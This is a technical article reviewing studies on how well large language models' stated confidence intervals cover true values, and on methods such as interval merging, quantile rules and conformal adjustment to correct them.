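|---|---|---|---|
| Single interval | 18.3% | 60.3% | 68.0% |
| Chosen from three | 18.1% | 60.6% | 67.5% |
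| Newly proposed | 14.9% | 51.0% | 58.9% |

The model's choice was no better than a random sample, and the intervals it proposed itself were worse. The results were similar with nine samples. The psychological studies that inspired the experiment found that people tend to give better intervals after seeing other people's answers. The model saw only its own answers, not those of others who know different things.

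Another part of the study added misleading hints to the prompt, such as "I vaguely remember the answer is", followed by a random interval. The hints were meant to test the model's confidence, but they raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage on FinQA from 18.3% to between 44.6% and 49.6%, depending on the wording. Coverage rose because the researchers generated the intervals around the correct answer, so the hints partly revealed it. They acknowledge this and recommend using hints far from the truth. The results therefore don't show whether errors from opposite hints cancel.

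### Thirty intervals per task

Brenne and Meske asked for a 90% interval with each numerical estimate in their study, which allows a small test with newer models. They averaged the interval endpoints from 30 runs. Each table cell shows the share of single intervals that contained the true value, then whether the averaged interval did.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Three models pooled |
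|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average income | 97%, yes | 37%, yes | 83%, yes | 73%, yes |
| Rebuilding the subway | 50%, no | 30%, no | 53%, no | 43%, yes |
| Restaurant spending | 90%, yes | 57%, yes | 50%, no | 67%, yes |
| Petrol used by a car | 87%, yes | 87%, yes | 63%, yes | 77%, yes |
| Blood donations | 80%, yes | 80%, yes | 97%, yes | 87%, yes |
| Google share price | 37%, yes | 23%, no | 77%, yes | 63%, yes |
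| Amazon share price | 50%, no | 30%, no | 57%, yes | 73%, yes |
| Disney+ subscribers | 100%, yes | 87%, yes | 50%, yes | 83%, yes |
| All eight tasks | 74%, 6 of 8 | 54%, 5 of 8 | 66%, 6 of 8 | 71%, 8 of 8 |

Averaging intervals worked similarly to a majority vote. The averaged interval contained the true value in 21 of the 22 cases where more than half of the single intervals did, and in four of the other ten.

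Averaging a single model's intervals did about as well as using one of them alone. Pooling intervals across models looks better, particularly on the subway task, where every model's own averaged interval missed the true cost. GPT-5 and Gemini mostly overestimated the cost and Claude mostly underestimated it, so the pooled interval fell between theirs and contained the true figure.

Eight tasks are too few to measure coverage. If averaged intervals had 90% coverage, six or fewer hits out of eight would still occur 19% of the time. If the pooled averages had only 71% coverage, like the single intervals that went into them, eight hits out of eight would occur about 6% of the time. The four columns use the same eight tasks, so they are not four independent tests. Brenne and Meske report no interval scores.

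Wider intervals tended to go with larger errors. The rank correlation between relative width and relative error was 0.57 for GPT-5, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude. But these correlations combine all eight tasks, and Brenne and Meske point out that hard tasks may produce both wide intervals and large errors. The correlations therefore don't show that the narrower of two samples for the same question is better, which would be the reason to give it more weight.

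Different models can also share their errors. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models supplied starting estimates for statistical analyses of small datasets. On one dataset, estimates from models from two companies had a correlation of 0.985, about the same as the 0.983 between repeated estimates from one model. Errors were also as strongly correlated across different wordings of the prompt as across identical calls.

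The same paper simulated what happens when a merging rule ignores the error that samples share. The log pool multiplies probability distributions together, which makes the result narrower if each sample counts as new evidence. Coverage of its 90% intervals fell from 70% with one sample to 33% with ten. A rule based on the pooled mean and variance produced intervals that were too wide, with 99% coverage.

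### If each sample shows only a slice of the model's belief

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation for the narrow intervals that leads to a different merging rule. They suppose that a model has a reasonable overall probability distribution for the answer, but that each call uses only a random slice of it. Each slice contains the same share β of the probability, and its starting point is equally likely to be anywhere that leaves room for the whole slice. The model then gives an interval as if the slice were the entire distribution.

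Suppose the overall belief is uniform between 0 and 1, β is 0.6 and the stated confidence is 90%. A slice starts at some point s between 0 and 0.4 and ends at s + 0.6. The model leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, which is 0.03, and answers [s + 0.03, s + 0.57]. Every such interval is 0.54 long, so its coverage is 54% if the overall belief is accurate.

The lower bounds range from 0.03 to 0.43, and the upper bounds from 0.57 to 0.97. Epstein and colleagues' rule takes a low quantile of the lower bounds and a high quantile of the upper bounds. For a 90% interval, these are the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds.

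| Rule | Result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, with s = 0.1 | [0.13, 0.67] | 54% |
| Endpoint mean of many samples | [0.23, 0.77] | 54% |
| Quantile rule, many samples | [0.05, 0.95] | 90% |
| Union of many samples | [0.03, 0.97] | 94% |

The quantile rule works for any β, so a user doesn't need to know the size of the slices. With stated confidence 1 − α, the lower bound has a share s + αβ/2 of the overall belief below it, where s now stands for the share below the start of the slice and is uniform between 0 and 1 − β. The α/2 quantile of this quantity is

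αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2

which is the correct position for the lower endpoint. The same argument works for the upper one. The proof also holds for beliefs that aren't uniform, as long as they are continuous and have no gaps.

Estimating a low quantile takes many samples. With fewer than about 20 samples, the 5% quantile is close to the smallest lower bound, so the rule gives nearly the same result as the union. For a 99% interval, the rule uses the 0.5% quantile, which requires about 200 samples. Beyond that, accuracy improves with the square root of the number of samples. The paper's formula for the remaining error contains √(1 − β), but the standard result for sample quantiles has 1 − β instead, so the rule should be somewhat more accurate than the paper states.

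Epstein and colleagues prove the rule but do not test it. Their experiments use one interval per question. In an appendix, they describe a related method, which draws many answers at a tuned temperature and takes their quantiles, but they dropped it because it required too much sampling.

Bahaj and colleagues' results allow two indirect checks, and the hypothesis does poorly on both. If slices were the only problem, coverage would be β times the stated confidence. GPT-4o-mini's 67.1% coverage on MMLU at a stated 95% would imply 42% at a stated 60%, but the measured figure was 68.9%. The hypothesis can explain why coverage stays low when a prompt asks for 99% instead of 90%, but not why it is about the same at 60%.

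The second check uses the union of 90% intervals from three samples, with β calculated from the coverage of a single interval. Under the hypothesis, the lowest and highest of three random starting points are (1 − β)/2 apart on average, so the union should have coverage 0.9β + (1 − β)/2.

| Questions | Single 90% interval | Union of 3, predicted | Union of 3, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 19.0% | 58% | 34.5% |
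| Medical | 60.4% | 77% | 70.6% |
| MMLU | 68.2% | 80% | 76.2% |

The unions gained less than predicted on all three sets, and far less on the finance questions in FinQA. One likely reason is that the model's overall belief was wrong. The quantile rule can at best recover that belief, not correct it. The prompt as described also contains no company report, only a question, so the model may have had little to base a belief on for FinQA.

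When a model's token probabilities are available, they can be used to estimate its uncertainty with less computation than repeated sampling. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer FermiEval questions with a single whole number, the power of ten. They read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens and kept the most probable numbers until their probabilities added up to the stated confidence. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest number kept.

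| Stated confidence | Coverage, asked for an interval | Coverage, from token probabilities | Score, asked for an interval | Score, from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage rose at every level, but at 90% the interval score got worse because the penalty for extra width outweighed the reduction in penalties for misses. The same could be true of the unions in Bahaj and colleagues' study.

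### Correcting intervals with known answers

A user who has similar questions with known answers can measure how far the intervals miss and widen new ones accordingly. This is conformal adjustment. In the version that Epstein and colleagues use, it takes four steps:

1. Get an interval [L, U] from the model for each of n questions with known answers.
2. Give each question a score, the larger of L − y and y − U, where y is the true value. The score is positive if the interval misses and negative if y lies inside it.
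3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new question, change the interval to [L − q, U + q].

Suppose a user wants 80% coverage and has nine questions, with scores of −8, −5, −3, −1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 30. The position is 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, and the eighth score is 12, so q is 12. A new interval of [40, 60] then becomes [28, 72]. If the original intervals are too wide, q is negative and the method narrows them.

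If the new question comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The adjusted interval contains the true value when that rank is one of the eight lowest, which happens 80% of the time. This guarantee requires no assumption about the model or the shape of its errors. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, also report that with n old questions, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), which is 10 points here and one point with 99 questions.

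The guarantee holds on average over questions of the same kind. If half of the questions are about medicine and half about finance, 90% coverage overall could mean 99% on the first and 81% on the second. The guarantee fails if new questions are harder than the old ones. The method needs at least 9 known answers for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the position in step 3 is higher than n, so no score is available.

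On FermiEval, the adjustment brought every model's coverage close to the stated level. It also improved the interval scores, so the better coverage outweighed the penalty for wider intervals. The table gives averages over the three commercial models.

| Stated confidence | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

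The paper's abstract gives the last reduction as 54%, which matches the figure for GPT-4o-mini alone. For that model, the adjustment also scored better than the token probabilities at every level.

Adding the same amount to every interval works on FermiEval because the answers are powers of ten, so each unit is always a factor of ten. It would not work for a set that includes both percentages and salaries. Hobor and colleagues therefore scaled the adjustment to each interval's width, w. Their score is the distance between the model's best estimate and the truth, divided by w. The new interval runs from q × w below the estimate to q × w above it.

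30% of the questions were used to find q, and the rest were used for testing. Coverage rose from 9–44% to near 95% in most cases. Typically, q was between 2 and 5. The paper's formula gives a new width of 2qw, so the intervals became 4 to 10 times as wide, not two to five times as the paper describes. The paper also recommends at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, but guaranteeing 95% coverage requires 19.

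Conformal adjustment can follow any merging rule, because its guarantee doesn't depend on where the original intervals came from. A user could average ten samples for each question, apply the four steps to the averages and get the promised coverage even if all ten samples share an error. The questions with known answers also need ten samples each, so 100 of them would take 1,000 calls. Since the adjustment provides the coverage, the best merging rule is the one that gives the narrowest intervals after adjustment.

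### Merging the intervals of several judges

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Lihui Liu, 2026) combines merging with conformal adjustment, but it merges intervals from different models instead of repeated samples from one model. Three models rated summaries and chains of reasoning, and human ratings served as the true values. The method first builds conformal intervals for each model, as Sheng and colleagues did. It then averages the endpoints, giving more weight to models that agreed with the group in the past, and applies a second conformal adjustment to the merged interval. Using separate data for each adjustment should guarantee 90% coverage.

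The reported results do not match that guarantee. The table shows some of these results for two sets of reasoning tasks, e-SNLI and GSM8K, with three of the methods for building the first intervals.

| Method and tasks | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHR, e-SNLI | 72.2% | 72.0% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
| LVD, GSM8K | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
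| CQR, GSM8K | 95.7% | 95.6% | 95.3% | 95.5% |

In each row, the merged coverage and most of the other merged results are almost the same as the plain average of the three models' results. A second adjustment should have widened the first row's intervals until coverage reached about 90%, but coverage fell almost 19 points short. These figures are averages over 30 random splits of the data, so an unlucky split can't explain the shortfall. Either the second adjustment did not work as described or the reported numbers don't include it.

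The merged intervals weren't reliably narrower either. With the LVD method on GSM8K, they had an average width of 2.95 rating points, while Qwen2.5-72B alone had almost the same coverage with a width of 2.83.

Rounding the endpoints to whole ratings had a larger effect than merging. Ratings are whole numbers, so an interval of [2.2, 3.9] can become [2, 4], which includes two more possible ratings. For Qwen2.5-72B with LVD on e-SNLI, this kind of adjustment raised coverage from 86.0% to 95.5%. Sheng and colleagues also found that the midpoint of a single judge's interval was closer to people's ratings than the judge's original score. Showing the judge its own interval and asking it to rate again did not reliably help.
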